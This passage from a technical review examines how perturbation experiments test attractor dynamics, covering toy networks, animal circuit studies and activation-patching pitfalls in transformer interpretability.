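The first impostor is a two-unit version of the steady-input case from the previous section. It follows ẋ = −x + u. The input u is fixed during each trial, here at (0.7, 0.3), and varies between trials along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. After either push, the displacement decays as e^(−t).

The second impostor resembles the idle accumulator v from the first section. It contains the true line attractor, but its output comes from a third unit that gets the same value from a separate source, so moving the state along the line does not change the output.

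| System | State after (0.1, 0.1) | State after (0.1, −0.1) | Output after (0.1, 0.1) | Output after (0.1, −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line attractor, output x₁ − x₂ | returns to (0.7, 0.3) | stays at (0.8, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Fixed input on the line, output x₁ − x₂ | returns to (0.7, 0.3) | returns to (0.7, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Line attractor, output from a third unit | returns to (0.7, 0.3) | stays at (0.8, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

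The off-manifold push has the same result in all three systems, so return to the line cannot distinguish them. Khona and Fiete treat return as necessary but not sufficient for an attractor, because a feedforward projection that carries only a few dimensions into a circuit will also erase pushes along all other dimensions. They put more weight on whether the same set of states persists when the experimenter removes inputs that favour particular states. In the first impostor, removing u sends every state to (0, 0).

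An on-manifold push that persists also helps to locate the attractor. A region that only copies an attractor elsewhere behaves like the first impostor, with the upstream region supplying u, so a push to it decays. Khona and Fiete point out that a lasting change therefore means the pushed region is in or upstream of the attractor. A push that decays is consistent with both a copy of a real attractor and a plain input-driven response.

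Persistence is not sufficient either. Suppose two units do not interact and hold whatever value they last received, so ẋ = 0 between inputs. If the task's inputs only move them along x₁ + x₂ = 1, the on-manifold push gives exactly the result in the table's first row. The state stays at (0.8, 0.2) and the output becomes 0.6. The off-manifold push also leaves the output at 0.4, but the state now stays at (0.8, 0.4). The difference appears only in the state, so a test has to score both the state and the output.

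A brief change in the output is weak evidence as well. If the readout of the line attractor were x₁ + x₂, it would equal 1 everywhere on the line. The push off the line would briefly raise the output to 1.2 before decaying, while the push along the line would persist without ever changing the output.

### Choosing the directions

A researcher making these comparisons in a trained network first needs to know the manifold's direction at the state being pushed. For a curved manifold, Ságodi and colleagues ran their networks without input, kept the slow parts of the trajectories and fitted a smooth closed curve to points on the ring. The derivative of such a curve gives the tangent at each point.

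The direction of an off-manifold push takes more care, because a push at right angles to the line need not return to its starting point. Consider a network with a line of fixed points at y = 0:

ẋ = 2y, ẏ = −y

A push of 0.1 in y is perpendicular to the line. As y decays, it drives x, so the state returns to the line with a lasting shift of 0.2 in x. A researcher who expected every perpendicular push to leave the output unchanged would wrongly reject a true line attractor.

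The left eigenvector ℓ from the sentiment analysis solves this problem. If the slow mode has left and right eigenvectors ℓ and r, scaled so that ℓ · r = 1, a push δ leaves a displacement of about r(ℓ · δ) after the other modes have decayed. In the example, ℓ = (1, 2), so the push (−0.2, 0.1) has no component along ℓ and disappears. For a symmetric W, as in the two-unit network, ℓ and r point the same way and the problem does not arise.

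Random pushes are poor tests of persistence. In a network of N units, the component of a random push along any given line is typically only 1/√N of the push's length, which is a tenth for 100 units and a hundredth for 10,000. Jazayeri and Afraz make the same point about untargeted stimulation, which will usually miss a low-dimensional manifold. They count a null result from an off-manifold push among the least informative results, because the area may be irrelevant or the push may have missed the pattern that matters. A push can also be on-manifold for the recorded neurons but off-manifold for the whole system. This can cause artificial responses, a separate problem discussed in a later section.

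### Size, timing and input

Pushes off and along the manifold should have the same length, because otherwise a difference in their effects may only reflect a difference in strength. But if the state normally varies widely along the manifold and barely leaves it, a push of a given length is small along the manifold and extreme off it. The researcher should therefore repeat the comparison with pushes scaled to the natural spread in each direction. It also helps to test a range of sizes and both signs, because a single size can't show whether the effect grows gradually or jumps abruptly.

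A control group of neurons can serve the same purpose as a control direction. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) describes a design that starts with a 100-neuron network trained to remember two bits. It adds 100 neurons whose activity does not feed the two latent variables that hold the memory, though about 20 of them are tuned to the remembered states. The added neurons can still influence the original ones through random connections, so a lack of wiring alone can't explain a difference between the groups. The original neurons receive one 5-millisecond pulse, while the added neurons receive several pulses over 100 milliseconds, so a null result in the added group would be hard to attribute to weak stimulation.

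The time between the push and the readout matters as much as the size of the push. In the first impostor, an on-manifold push raises the output to 0.6, which then falls back as 0.4 + 0.2e^(−t). After 0.1 time units the output is still 0.58 and looks like that of a line attractor, but after 3 units it is 0.41. If the task lasts long enough, the wait should be several times the decay time of the slowest off-manifold mode.

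The sentiment network from the first section shows how narrow the margin can be. If the linear account held, a push halfway through an average review would keep about 92% of its size to the end along the slowest mode, and 42% along either of the next two. Both pushes would affect the final prediction, and the evidence for a line would be the ratio of their remaining sizes.

When activity changes during a task, the right target state also depends on time. Jazayeri and Afraz therefore treat time as an extra axis, with a separate manifold for each time point. By this standard, pushing the network into a late-trial state early in the trial is off-manifold, because the network reaches that state only later.

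The input should be the same with and without the push. In an artificial network, the cleanest way to do this is to run an unperturbed copy with the same input and noise, and measure the difference between the two runs. If the network's output influences its next input, as it does when a model generates text, the researcher has to give the pushed run the input recorded from the unperturbed run. Otherwise, the effect of the push might persist through the text instead of the network's state.

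### Predicting the result before measuring it

The twin run also gives the linear prediction its exact form. For a small push δ₀, the difference between the runs k steps later is approximately

δ_k ≈ J_{k−1} … J₁J₀ δ₀

where each J is the Jacobian at the state and input of the unperturbed run at that step. With readout weights w, the predicted change in output is w · δ_k. At a fixed point with constant input, all the Jacobians are the same, and the long-run prediction reduces to w · r(ℓ · δ₀) for a mode with eigenvalue 1. For the two-unit network and the push (0.1, −0.1), this gives 0.2, the difference between 0.6 and 0.4.

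Computing this number before the experiment makes the test much stricter, because many accounts imply that a push will change the output somehow, but far fewer give the right sign, size and duration. The state score is the fraction of the predicted displacement that remains, and the output score is the observed change divided by the predicted one. For the on-manifold push, the line attractor scores 1 on both. Against the same prediction, the first impostor scores 0 on both after a long enough wait, and the second scores 1 for the state and 0 for the output.

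Pushing the state to one target from several starting points is a further check, which follows from the outcomes that Jazayeri and Afraz distinguish. In the line attractor, pushes from (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.2) should both produce an output of 0.6. If each push instead adds the same bias from either starting point, it has changed behaviour without setting the stored value.

If an on-manifold push persists but the output does not change, Jazayeri and Afraz conclude only that either the correlation with behaviour is incidental or controlling the behaviour requires other or additional neurons. A network might store two copies of a value and use the second when they differ. In that case, the next experiment would push both copies together.

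### Where the linear prediction fails

The two-unit network follows its linear equations only while both activities are below 1. If an equal push to both units from (0.7, 0.3) adds at most 0.3 to each, the network returns exactly to its starting point. After a larger push, the first unit reduces the second unit's drive to zero, and the two activities no longer change at the same rate. A push of (0.5, 0.5) leaves the output at 0.377 instead of 0.4, and a push of (1, 1) leaves it at 0.265. Both pushes had a lasting effect even though they were purely off-manifold. The network returns exactly after a push of any size in the opposite direction, because the activities never cross the threshold.

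The lasting effect of a push along a bounded line attractor also saturates. The line here ends at (1, 0), so a push of (0.5, −0.5) leaves the state at that point with an output of 1, although the linear equations predict a permanent move to (1.2, −0.2) and an output of 1.4. A researcher who used only large pushes could therefore mistake the end point for a discrete attractor.

Curvature causes a similar error. On a ring of radius 1, a straight push of length a along the tangent lands outside the ring. If the state then returns radially, its angle has changed by arctan a. For a = 0.1, this is almost exactly a radians, but for a = 1 it is 45°, whereas moving the same distance along the ring would change the angle by 57°. Copying in a state recorded at the desired angle avoids the problem.

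Eigenvalues can also be misleading about the first few steps. Khona and Fiete note that in networks with asymmetric connections, a displacement can grow considerably before it decays, even if the only attractor is a single point. The full product of Jacobians captures this growth, but the eigenvalues alone do not. The growing displacement may also carry the state out of the range where any of the Jacobians apply.

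*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2025) sets out more general limits. The region around a fixed point where linearisation is valid cannot contain a second isolated fixed point or a cycle. At a slow point, linearisation is not valid even locally, because the state is already moving. A twin run partly avoids this problem because it compares two moving states, but only while they stay close together.

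Marraffa and colleagues analyzed a 100-unit network that judges one of two signals, depending on a context cue. Earlier work had explained the network with a line attractor made of slow points. With the signals off, they found a stable fixed point near the states where trials begin, with one slow direction leading to it. With a signal on, they found an unstable fixed point between two stable ones, one for each choice. A push along the slow direction should therefore fade gradually when the signals are off, but when a signal is on, the state should end at one of the two choices. A Jacobian computed with the signals off gives the wrong prediction for a network receiving a signal.

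The signal also moved the unstable point along the manifold, which shifted the boundary between the choices. For one signal value, the input's direct push along the manifold was towards the wrong choice, but the network reached the right one because it started on the correct side of the boundary. To describe this behaviour, Marraffa and colleagues replaced the linear model with a fifth-order polynomial on a curved one-dimensional manifold. The polynomial includes all three fixed points, so it can capture a switch that linearisation around any one of them would not.

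### Finding the boundary between basins

A discrete attractor needs a test of its threshold. The boundary between two basins is called a *separatrix*, and if the update rule is available, binary search can find a point on it. The researcher starts the network halfway between two stable states, sees where it settles, and repeats the test at the midpoint of the half that contains the boundary. Ten runs locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance.

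Runs that start near the boundary take a long time to settle. In ẋ = x − x³, a state that starts at 0.1 needs 3.0 time units to reach 0.9, and one that starts at 0.01 needs 5.3. Two units after a push from −1 to 0.01, the state has only reached 0.07. A small push from −1 would have decayed to about 2% of its size by then, so an experimenter who stopped measuring at that point might wrongly conclude that the system had stored an intermediate value. A longer measurement would show the state settling at 1.

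The smallest push that switches the state usually does not point directly at the other attractor. Suppose the stable states are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the boundary between them is the diagonal line y = x. Starting from (−1, 0), a push straight toward the other state reaches the boundary after a distance of 1, while a push perpendicular to the boundary reaches it after only 0.71. So if a push in one direction fails to switch the state, that is weak evidence that the second attractor does not exist.

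Dabholkar and Barak developed a method for finding such short routes in high-dimensional networks. They train a separate neural network to approximate a function ψ of the state that satisfies

∇ψ(x) · f(x) = λψ(x), with λ > 0

where f gives the velocity of the state. Along any trajectory, ψ then grows in proportion to e^(λt). A state on the boundary never reaches either attractor, and the useful solutions are zero there and have opposite signs on the two sides. The equation also has useless solutions, including one that is zero across a whole basin, so the training penalises functions whose average is far from zero. Minimising the distance from a starting state to the surface ψ = 0 gives an estimate of the smallest switching push.

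In a three-unit network that remembered two bits, a push based on ψ switched the memory, while a push of the same size aimed at the desired attractor did not. Dabholkar and Barak then tested a 64-unit network that remembered one bit. They drew random curves between its two stable states, started the network from 100 points on each curve and recorded where it settled. The crossings between the two basins of attraction predicted from ψ closely matched the real ones. The push based on ψ was also shorter than the direct route and the routes along the curves.

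This method can find boundaries that a fixed-point search would miss. One of the test systems has no fixed points, only two stable cycles, of radius 1 and 3, separated by an unstable cycle of radius 2. The method recovered the boundary at radius 2. But it requires the velocity throughout state space, which brain recordings do not provide, and a small error in the equation for ψ does not guarantee a small error in the boundary.

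### Recovery to a different attractor in neural cellular automata

Activity can return to a stable cycle after a push without recovering its original timing. A push along the cycle permanently shifts the timing of the rhythm, while a push away from it decays. *A spiral attractor network drives rhythmic locomotion* lists three conditions for a periodic attractor: the activity quickly reaches its manifold and stays there, it reaches the same manifold every time, and it returns after a perturbation. Testing the last condition requires comparing the activity after the perturbation with the original manifold, because a system can recover its normal output and still end up on a different manifold.

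Kvalsund and Stovold (2026), in *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, found what appears to be a case of this. A *neural cellular automaton* is a grid of cells that repeatedly update themselves from their neighbours, all using the same small neural network. Theirs follows a well-known model that grows an image of a green gecko from a seed and repairs it after damage. The grid has 40 × 40 cells with 16 channels each, so its state consists of 25,600 numbers. The training loss constrains only the few channels that make up the picture. The original model updates a random subset of cells at each step, but they updated every cell to make the system deterministic.

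Kvalsund and Stovold trained three versions of such an automaton from different random starts, and all three kept oscillating. Researchers often assume that these automata settle at fixed points, because the picture stops changing. The first version followed a simple cycle about 0.017 units across, far too small to see in the picture. The other two had more complex rhythms, one with about four independent frequencies and the other with about three.

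They then perturbed the first and third versions. The small pushes added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to the living cells, and all the displayed runs returned to their original attractors. The large pushes erased a circular patch of the gecko, damage the automata had learned to repair. Every run regained the image, but some ended in a second pattern of oscillation. In the first version, this pattern's average state was 0.6 units from that of the original cycle, compared with 0.0009 for a run that returned to that cycle. In the third version, the distances were 1.7 and 0.004. Comparing averages is useful because it ignores shifts in timing along the cycle.

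An experimenter who scored only the image would have counted every run as a return to the attractor, but in the first version the second pattern was about 35 cycle widths away from the original cycle. In the third version, the runs that reached the second pattern ended within 0.004 of each other, which suggests that they had converged on one destination rather than being scattered partway through recovery.

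Kvalsund and Stovold leave open whether the second pattern is a separate attractor or a stable motion within the original basin. They ran the automata for only 1,500 steps after each push, and the result may not extend to automata with random updates. Longer runs with small pushes applied to the second pattern would test whether it is a separate attractor. Erasing part of the image again after the shift to the second pattern would test whether that shift affects later repair.

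## What have perturbations of neural circuits shown?

Several teams have directly changed the state of a brain circuit and observed what the activity and the animal did next. These experiments are more limited than the tests in the previous section, which suit a network that the researcher can copy, push in any direction and read out completely. In an animal, researchers can stimulate only some neurons, record only some neurons and compare only averages over trials. The first section listed five claims: (a) the structure exists, (b) the circuit's own dynamics maintain it, (c) the task's trajectories reach it, (d) its state encodes the task variable, and (e) later computation uses that state. The experiments support (b) much better than (e).

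### Moving the heading signal of a fly

E-PG neurons in the centre of a fruit fly's brain form a physical ring, and a single bump of activity on the ring follows the fly's heading. In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) imaged these neurons while tethered flies flew in an arena where the visual scene turned as they steered. They then used a laser to activate a small part of the ring. As a new bump grew there, the old one faded and disappeared.

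After the stimulation ended, the new bump settled at the height that visual scenes normally produce. It then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away. Apart from the drift, this is expected of a ring attractor after an on-manifold perturbation.

Kim and colleagues found that in darkness, with no visual input to guide it, an artificial bump of activity moved gradually to neighbouring positions, as it would on a ring. A circuit in which separate groups of neurons compete, and the winner silences the rest, could also hold a single bump, but that bump should sometimes vanish and reappear far away. They also stimulated two places at once, one at fixed power and the other at increasing power. Once the increasing power passed a threshold, the second bump always suppressed the first, which suggests that the neurons inhibit one another through the circuit.

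These results are good evidence for (a) and (b), and the match between bump and heading during visually guided flight supports (c) and (d). There is little evidence for (e), because the artificial bump didn't significantly change the fly's behaviour. This isn't strong evidence against (e) either, because the flies had no target heading to hold, and in darkness a tethered fly's bump was on average unrelated to its turns even without stimulation. A better test would be to train a fly to keep a fixed course, move the bump by 90° and check whether the fly turns by 90° to compensate.

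### Adding up pulses in the mouse hypothalamus

A chain of unrecorded neurons could also have produced the recordings taken as evidence of a line attractor for aggression in the mouse hypothalamus. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) addressed this possibility in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* by stimulating selected neurons. The mice watched another male attack intruders, because the microscope required their heads to be fixed and they couldn't fight that way. In freely moving mice, about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the line attractor were the same for watching and fighting.

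A model fitted to the recordings had a slow dimension, x₁, along the line and a faster one, x₂, across it. After removing the other mice, the researchers used patterned laser light to activate five neurons at a time, chosen because they contributed strongly to one dimension. The pulses lasted 2 seconds each and came 20 seconds apart.

In eight mice, the effects of successive pulses to x₁ neurons added up. Activity along x₁ decayed slowly after each pulse and did not return to baseline before the next, so the state moved further along the line. The effect saturated after the third pulse, as it would near the end of a bounded line. In seven mice, pulses to x₂ neurons produced brief responses that decayed back to baseline. When an x₂ pulse followed x₁ pulses, the state returned to the position set by the x₁ pulses rather than to its original position. Stimulating neurons that contributed to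 neither dimension did not move the state along x₁ or x₂.

Vinograd and colleagues call the x₂ pulses off-manifold perturbations. The pulses push the state off the line, but they may not push it off the activity manifold, since x₂ also rises naturally when an intruder enters. The state's return to the new position is still the most informative result, because it shows that more than one place on the line attracts nearby states.

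Stimulating one x₁ neuron raised activity in other x₁ neurons, and about 36% of these influences were stronger than any influence of an x₁ neuron on an x₂ neuron. Across eight mice, the strength of connections among x₁ neurons was closely correlated with the line's decay time while the mice watched aggression (r² = 0.87). A feedforward chain would not be expected to produce this correlation, although a feedback loop through unrecorded cells could still contribute. Connection strength did not predict how fast activity rose when an intruder entered, so an outside input may drive the rise while the circuit itself maintains the level.

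The experiment also suggested how the circuit might avoid the fine tuning that line attractors usually need. In the simplest linear model, feedback of strength g lengthens the time constant of a synapse from τ to τ/(1 − g). To produce the measured decay times of roughly 50 to 200 seconds, g would have to lie between 0.998 and 0.9995 if the synapses were fast (0.1 seconds), but between 0.6 and 0.9 if they used slow chemical signalling (20 seconds). Vinograd and colleagues ran more detailed simulations, in which only networks with slow signalling matched the data. They did not measure the speed of the synapses directly.

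The stimulation caused no overt change in the behaviour of the head-fixed mice, so the experiment supports (a) and (b) but doesn't test (e). Vinograd and colleagues connect the circuit to behaviour through two correlations. Mice with stronger connections had a more stable line, and in an earlier study of freely moving mice, those with a more stable line were more aggressive. They therefore suggest that stronger connections may underlie greater aggressiveness. Within one group of animals, two positive correlations guarantee a positive third only if their r² values sum to more than 1. These correlations come from different groups in different situations, so even that guarantee doesn't apply. Moving the state along the line in a mouse that is free to attack would be a direct test.

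*Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations* reports a line attractor for reward history in the mouse habenula, a small region involved in processing reward. The perturbation data come from 1,078 neurons in only two mice, and one of the main measures is how long firing took to return to baseline. A slow return is consistent with both a leaky line attractor and gradual decay to a single fixed point. To distinguish the two, an experiment would need to show that the state can settle at more than one position, as the hypothalamus study did.

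### Switched plans in mouse frontal cortex

The most direct link between an attractor and behaviour comes from the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), an area that mice use to plan licks. Inagaki and colleagues (2019) recorded from ALM while mice received an instruction, waited through a delay and then licked in the instructed direction. During the delay, they briefly disturbed ALM activity with light. Activity normally moved towards one of two end points, one for each lick direction. After most disturbances it returned to the original end point. Occasionally it went to the other one, and the mouse then licked in the wrong direction.

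*Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of computational models of movement, explains why the disturbance was needed. Average activity in ALM ramps up before a lick, which could happen because the state shifts along a continuous attractor, decays towards a discrete one, or follows a discrete attractor that an external input moves. A continuous attractor would have kept some of the displacement. The review takes the quick recovery and the all-or-none switches as evidence for the third mechanism. Claim (b) therefore needs to be qualified, because although ALM restores the state to one of two places, an external input helps to set where those places are.

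The restoring force may also come from a larger circuit than the one the experimenter disturbs. Jazayeri and Afraz describe an earlier experiment on mouse premotor cortex in which silencing one hemisphere left the preparatory signal intact, while silencing both disrupted it strongly, even after accounting for the larger volume of silenced tissue. The hemispheres were coupled, and one could compensate for the other. Recovery after perturbing one hemisphere can therefore mean that an intact copy in the other restored the state.

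The wrong licks are evidence for (e), since the attractor account predicts which movement should follow a switch. But the experimenters controlled only the light, and not whether the state switched. Jazayeri and Afraz point out that a perturbation experiment establishes causation only for the variable the experimenter randomises, and relations among the other variables remain correlational. On trials when a mouse was less sure of its choice, both a switch and a mistake might have been more likely. If a stronger or better-aimed push switched the state on nearly every trial, the errors could be attributed to the push itself.

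Recordings made without a perturbation are weaker evidence for an attractor. In a different task, *Contextual gating of whisker-evoked responses by frontal cortex supports flexible decision making* found that ALM activity settled within about 200 milliseconds into an "apparent fixed point" while mice waited to respond. The state was the same whether or not a whisker stimulus arrived. However, the plot supporting this description shows two principal components that together explain about 22% of the variance in ALM, and a steady input could also hold activity in place.

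ALM may also work differently in other tasks. *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* used a task in which 48 mice varied the time of their licks over about 650 trials per session. The researchers concluded that ALM and the striatum, a deeper region, have specialised roles in an integrator whose ramping activity acts as an adjustable timer. An integrator needs graded states rather than just two end points, so evidence for a discrete attractor in ALM from one task may not apply to others. The timing task also suits tests of (e), because the researchers could decode the planned lick time from activity on each trial and so compare the size of a change in the state with the size of the change in behaviour.

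### Large pushes that leave the reach unchanged

Activity in motor cortex keeps changing during an arm movement, so the questions are whether the circuit's own dynamics guide the trajectory of that activity and whether the movement depends on that trajectory. In *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues stimulated motor and premotor cortex in four macaques trained to reach for a target after a delay.

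In two of the monkeys, 200-millisecond pulses of light activated excitatory neurons and moved the state further than the greatest distance between any two states during normal reaches. The displacement decayed rapidly once the light went off, and the path and speed of the reach did not change. The only behavioural effect was a modest delay in starting to move when stimulation of premotor cortex coincided with the go cue.

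The rapid decay was surprising because the push overlapped more than expected by chance with the directions in which activity varied most during reaching. A linear model fitted to unstimulated trials predicted that such a displacement would last much longer. The prediction may have failed because only the component of a push along the left eigenvectors of the slow modes lasts, and those eigenvectors need not align with the directions of high variance.

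The interaction between excitatory and inhibitory neurons could produce this misalignment, as an example with two units shows. Suppose an excitatory unit and an inhibitory unit both take the value 5E − 5I at each step, where E and I are their previous activities. A push of 1 to the excitatory unit moves the pair from (0, 0) to (1, 0). One step later the pair is at (5, 5), about seven times as far from (0, 0), and after another step it is back at (0, 0). Many inputs would produce this joint activity, so activity has high variance along the (1, 1) direction even though it disappears one step later.

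O'Shea and colleagues built networks of 1,500 to 2,500 units on this principle. They confined the slow dynamics needed for reaching to a subspace whose dimension was 1% of the number of units, so only about a tenth of a random push's length falls in it. Although they fitted the networks only to unstimulated trials, the networks reproduced the rapid decay. Because the researchers built the subspace into the networks, the match shows that this mechanism can produce the decay, but not that motor cortex uses it.

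In the other two monkeys, by contrast, electrical stimulation visibly deflected the hand in some sessions, mainly those in primary motor cortex. Besides shifting the neural state, the pulses drew the states for different reach directions closer together, and this contraction lasted for hundreds of milliseconds. Across the sessions in primary motor cortex, stronger contraction went with a larger change in hand velocity (R² = 0.63). The overall size of the shift in neural state did not predict the change in movement. In premotor cortex, the relation between contraction and movement was weaker and not significant.

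The contraction also tested the circuit's dynamics. In most datasets, the networks fitted without stimulation predicted how the contracted states would evolve over the next 200 milliseconds. If other brain areas simply imposed the trajectory on motor cortex, any local disturbance should have vanished quickly. None of these results identifies an attractor, but this one supports (b) for the dynamics of reaching. O'Shea and colleagues think, however, that those dynamics probably involve a loop between motor cortex and the thalamus.

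For (e), the experiment shows that a large neural response can have almost no effect on behaviour. The preprint's abstract makes the stronger claim that stimulation changes reaches only to the extent that it changes the state within the task subspace. The evidence for this is a correlation across a dozen sessions, nearly all of which used electrical stimulation. Electrode position and current also varied between sessions, so stronger stimulation might have independently increased the contraction and altered the movement. Targeted perturbations of equal size inside and outside the subspace would test the claim more directly.

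### Should a perturbation respect the natural activity?

Jazayeri and Afraz argue that perturbations should follow the natural patterns of activity as far as possible. They compare the brain to a clock whose atoms an experimenter can move individually. Moving a cogwheel's atoms at random would damage it and reveal little about its function, while moving them together would turn the wheel and show what it drives. Similarly, a behaviour may depend on a coordinated pattern of activity across many neurons. If a perturbation breaks that pattern, the resulting behaviour may have little to do with the circuit's usual role.

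One of their examples comes from colour vision. When researchers stimulated individual cone cells in the human retina, more finely than natural light does, people reported a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen before. Jazayeri and Afraz suspect that if colour research had begun with such experiments, it might have missed the principle that colour vision depends on three types of cone.

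Off-manifold perturbations can still be informative. If one controls the behaviour selectively, it shows that the features it disrupted don't matter for that behaviour. In songbirds, cooling a brain region called HVC slowed its sequence of activity to an unnatural speed but left the pattern at each moment normal. The song also slowed down but kept its overall structure, which is good evidence that HVC controls its timing.

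This argument is mainly about finding the activity that controls behaviour, and so about (d) and (e). For (b), off-manifold pushes are essential, because a restoring force acts only on a state that has left the attractor. The two-unit line attractor from the previous section belongs to a family that makes the point exactly. Let each unit excite itself with strength a and inhibit the other with strength 1 − a, where a is at least 0 and below 1, and give both a constant drive of 1 − a:

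ẋ₁ = −x₁ + ax₁ − (1 − a)x₂ + (1 − a)

ẋ₂ = −x₂ + ax₂ − (1 − a)x₁ + (1 − a)

The right-hand sides differ across values of a only by a common factor of 1 − a. The networks therefore have the same line of fixed points, x₁ + x₂ = 1, and keep the difference x₁ − x₂ forever, so an on-manifold push gives the same result in each. After an off-manifold push, the displacement decays at a rate of 2(1 − a), which is 2 when a = 0 and 0.2 when a = 0.9. Recordings of the settled states could not distinguish a strong restoring force from a weak one.

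Different models can also fit the same observations of a real circuit. The oculomotor integrator in the zebrafish brain holds eye position between movements, and a line attractor explains many observations of it. In *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*, Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues (2014) showed that many line-attractor models fit, differing in the relative strength of recurrent excitation and inhibition. They used optogenetic perturbations to learn more about the dynamics.

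The monkey experiments show another problem with making perturbations follow natural activity. Jazayeri and Afraz would find the manifold by recording from the unperturbed animal, but those recordings mostly show where activity varies. The light pulses overlapped with high-variance directions without changing the reach. A perturbation can overlap with these directions and still push activity off the manifold, but even on the manifold, only a few directions may affect later activity.

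Brain–computer interfaces can test (b) without stimulation. Recorded activity controls something outside the brain, such as a cursor, so the researcher can choose which patterns of activity to reward and then require an animal to produce familiar patterns in a different order. If the task determines the order, the animal should be able to learn the new one. If the circuit's connections fix the order, the old one should persist even when the animal loses rewards as a result. According to *Embodied sensorimotor control*, recent studies with such interfaces have shown that network connectivity constrains how activity unfolds over time. This supports (b) for the trajectories tested, but such a constraint could hold with or without an attractor.

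## When does the intervention itself produce the result?

Jazayeri and Afraz warned that a perturbation that disrupts a natural pattern of brain activity may reveal little about a circuit's usual role. Researchers can examine this problem directly in an artificial network because they can read every unit and rerun the same input repeatedly. They have found that a perturbation can produce the predicted output through a route the network never uses on ordinary inputs, which makes an unused state look functional. They have also found that a perturbation can give a misleading result by having no effect for reasons unrelated to an attractor.

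Most of the evidence comes from *transformers*, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector, the *residual stream*, for each token's position. Each layer in turn reads this vector and adds something to it. The usual intervention is *activation patching*. The researcher records an activation while the model processes one input and substitutes it for the corresponding activation while the model processes another.

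### States that never occur naturally

Combining parts of two natural states can produce a state that the network never visits. Grant, Han and colleagues prove this for a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, 1.41r from the centre. With enough patches, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the patched coordinates.

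They also measured three methods that researchers use on language models, and all three moved states away from their natural distribution. The first adds the average difference between two classes of states. The second rebuilds each state with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a model that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. The third, *distributed alignment search* (DAS), uses gradient descent to find a subspace that changes the output in a chosen way when patched.

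Grant and colleagues consider this divergence harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if W is the next weight matrix and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v to the state h changes nothing downstream. They consider the divergence pernicious if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a set of units or directions that is inactive on natural states but affects the output after the patch.

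Their example is a network with inputs (a, b, c, d) and three hidden units:

[0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5]₊, [b − 0.5]₊ and [a + b − c − d]₊

Negative values become zero, and the network reports class A if the sum of the three units is positive. The natural states of class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), each activate one of the first two units. Those of class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate none. The class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to either B state makes the network report A. For (0, 0, 1, 0), however, the only active unit is the third, which no natural state activates. Half the successes therefore come through the wrong unit, which a success rate of 100% would not show.

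As a possible safeguard, they suggest projecting the patched state onto the set of weighted averages of natural A states. In the example, this sends both patched states to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the sum is zero and the network no longer outputs A. The projection removes the artifact, but it also cancels the effect of the other patch, which had worked through an ordinary unit. An average of two natural states does not necessarily behave like a natural state in the network.

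A patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, whose score rises with a context value. When that value is 1, the patched state leads to C, although no natural state in the example does. An experimenter who tested the patch only at lower context values would have seen nothing unusual.

If the claim is only that a subspace can control the output, the intervention can act through a route the network does not normally use. To call a state a functional attractor, a study must also show that the network itself uses that state.

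### Waking a dormant pathway

A patch along a single direction can work even if the network never uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. Patching the value along a unit vector v from state h_A into state h_B gives

h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

For the patch to change the output as intended, the activation along v has to differ between the two inputs, and changing it has to affect the output. In an illusory direction, these two properties come from unrelated parts of v. One part varies with the input but is *disconnected* from the output. The other could affect the output but is *dormant*, meaning that it stays constant on natural inputs. Because the patch changes the activation along both parts of v, a difference in the disconnected part also changes the dormant part.

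Their smallest example copies its input x to its output through three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x), with output 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Patching the third unit's value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves the third unit unchanged, gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5.

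Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. In their task, two people go to a store, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. They used DAS to find a direction that carried the order of the names, and measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

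One experiment used DAS to find a direction in an MLP, a block within a layer that expands the 768-dimensional residual stream to 3,072 units and then compresses it again. The compression discards at least 2,304 dimensions, so the MLP has many disconnected directions. Patching the direction that DAS found reduced the preference by 46.7%, but only by 13.5% after the part that the compression discards was removed. Patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after the same kind of removal.

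The most telling result came from patching the whole MLP, which increased the preference for the right name by 8% instead of reducing it. This patch copies the value along the DAS direction together with everything else in the block, so the direction reduces the preference only when the experimenter patches it without the rest of the block's activity.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as facts about distributed representations. They argue that the removal test would also reject genuine directions. In the three-unit network, they split the third unit's direction into a part that doesn't affect the output and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching the second part alone moves the output from 1 to only 1.8.

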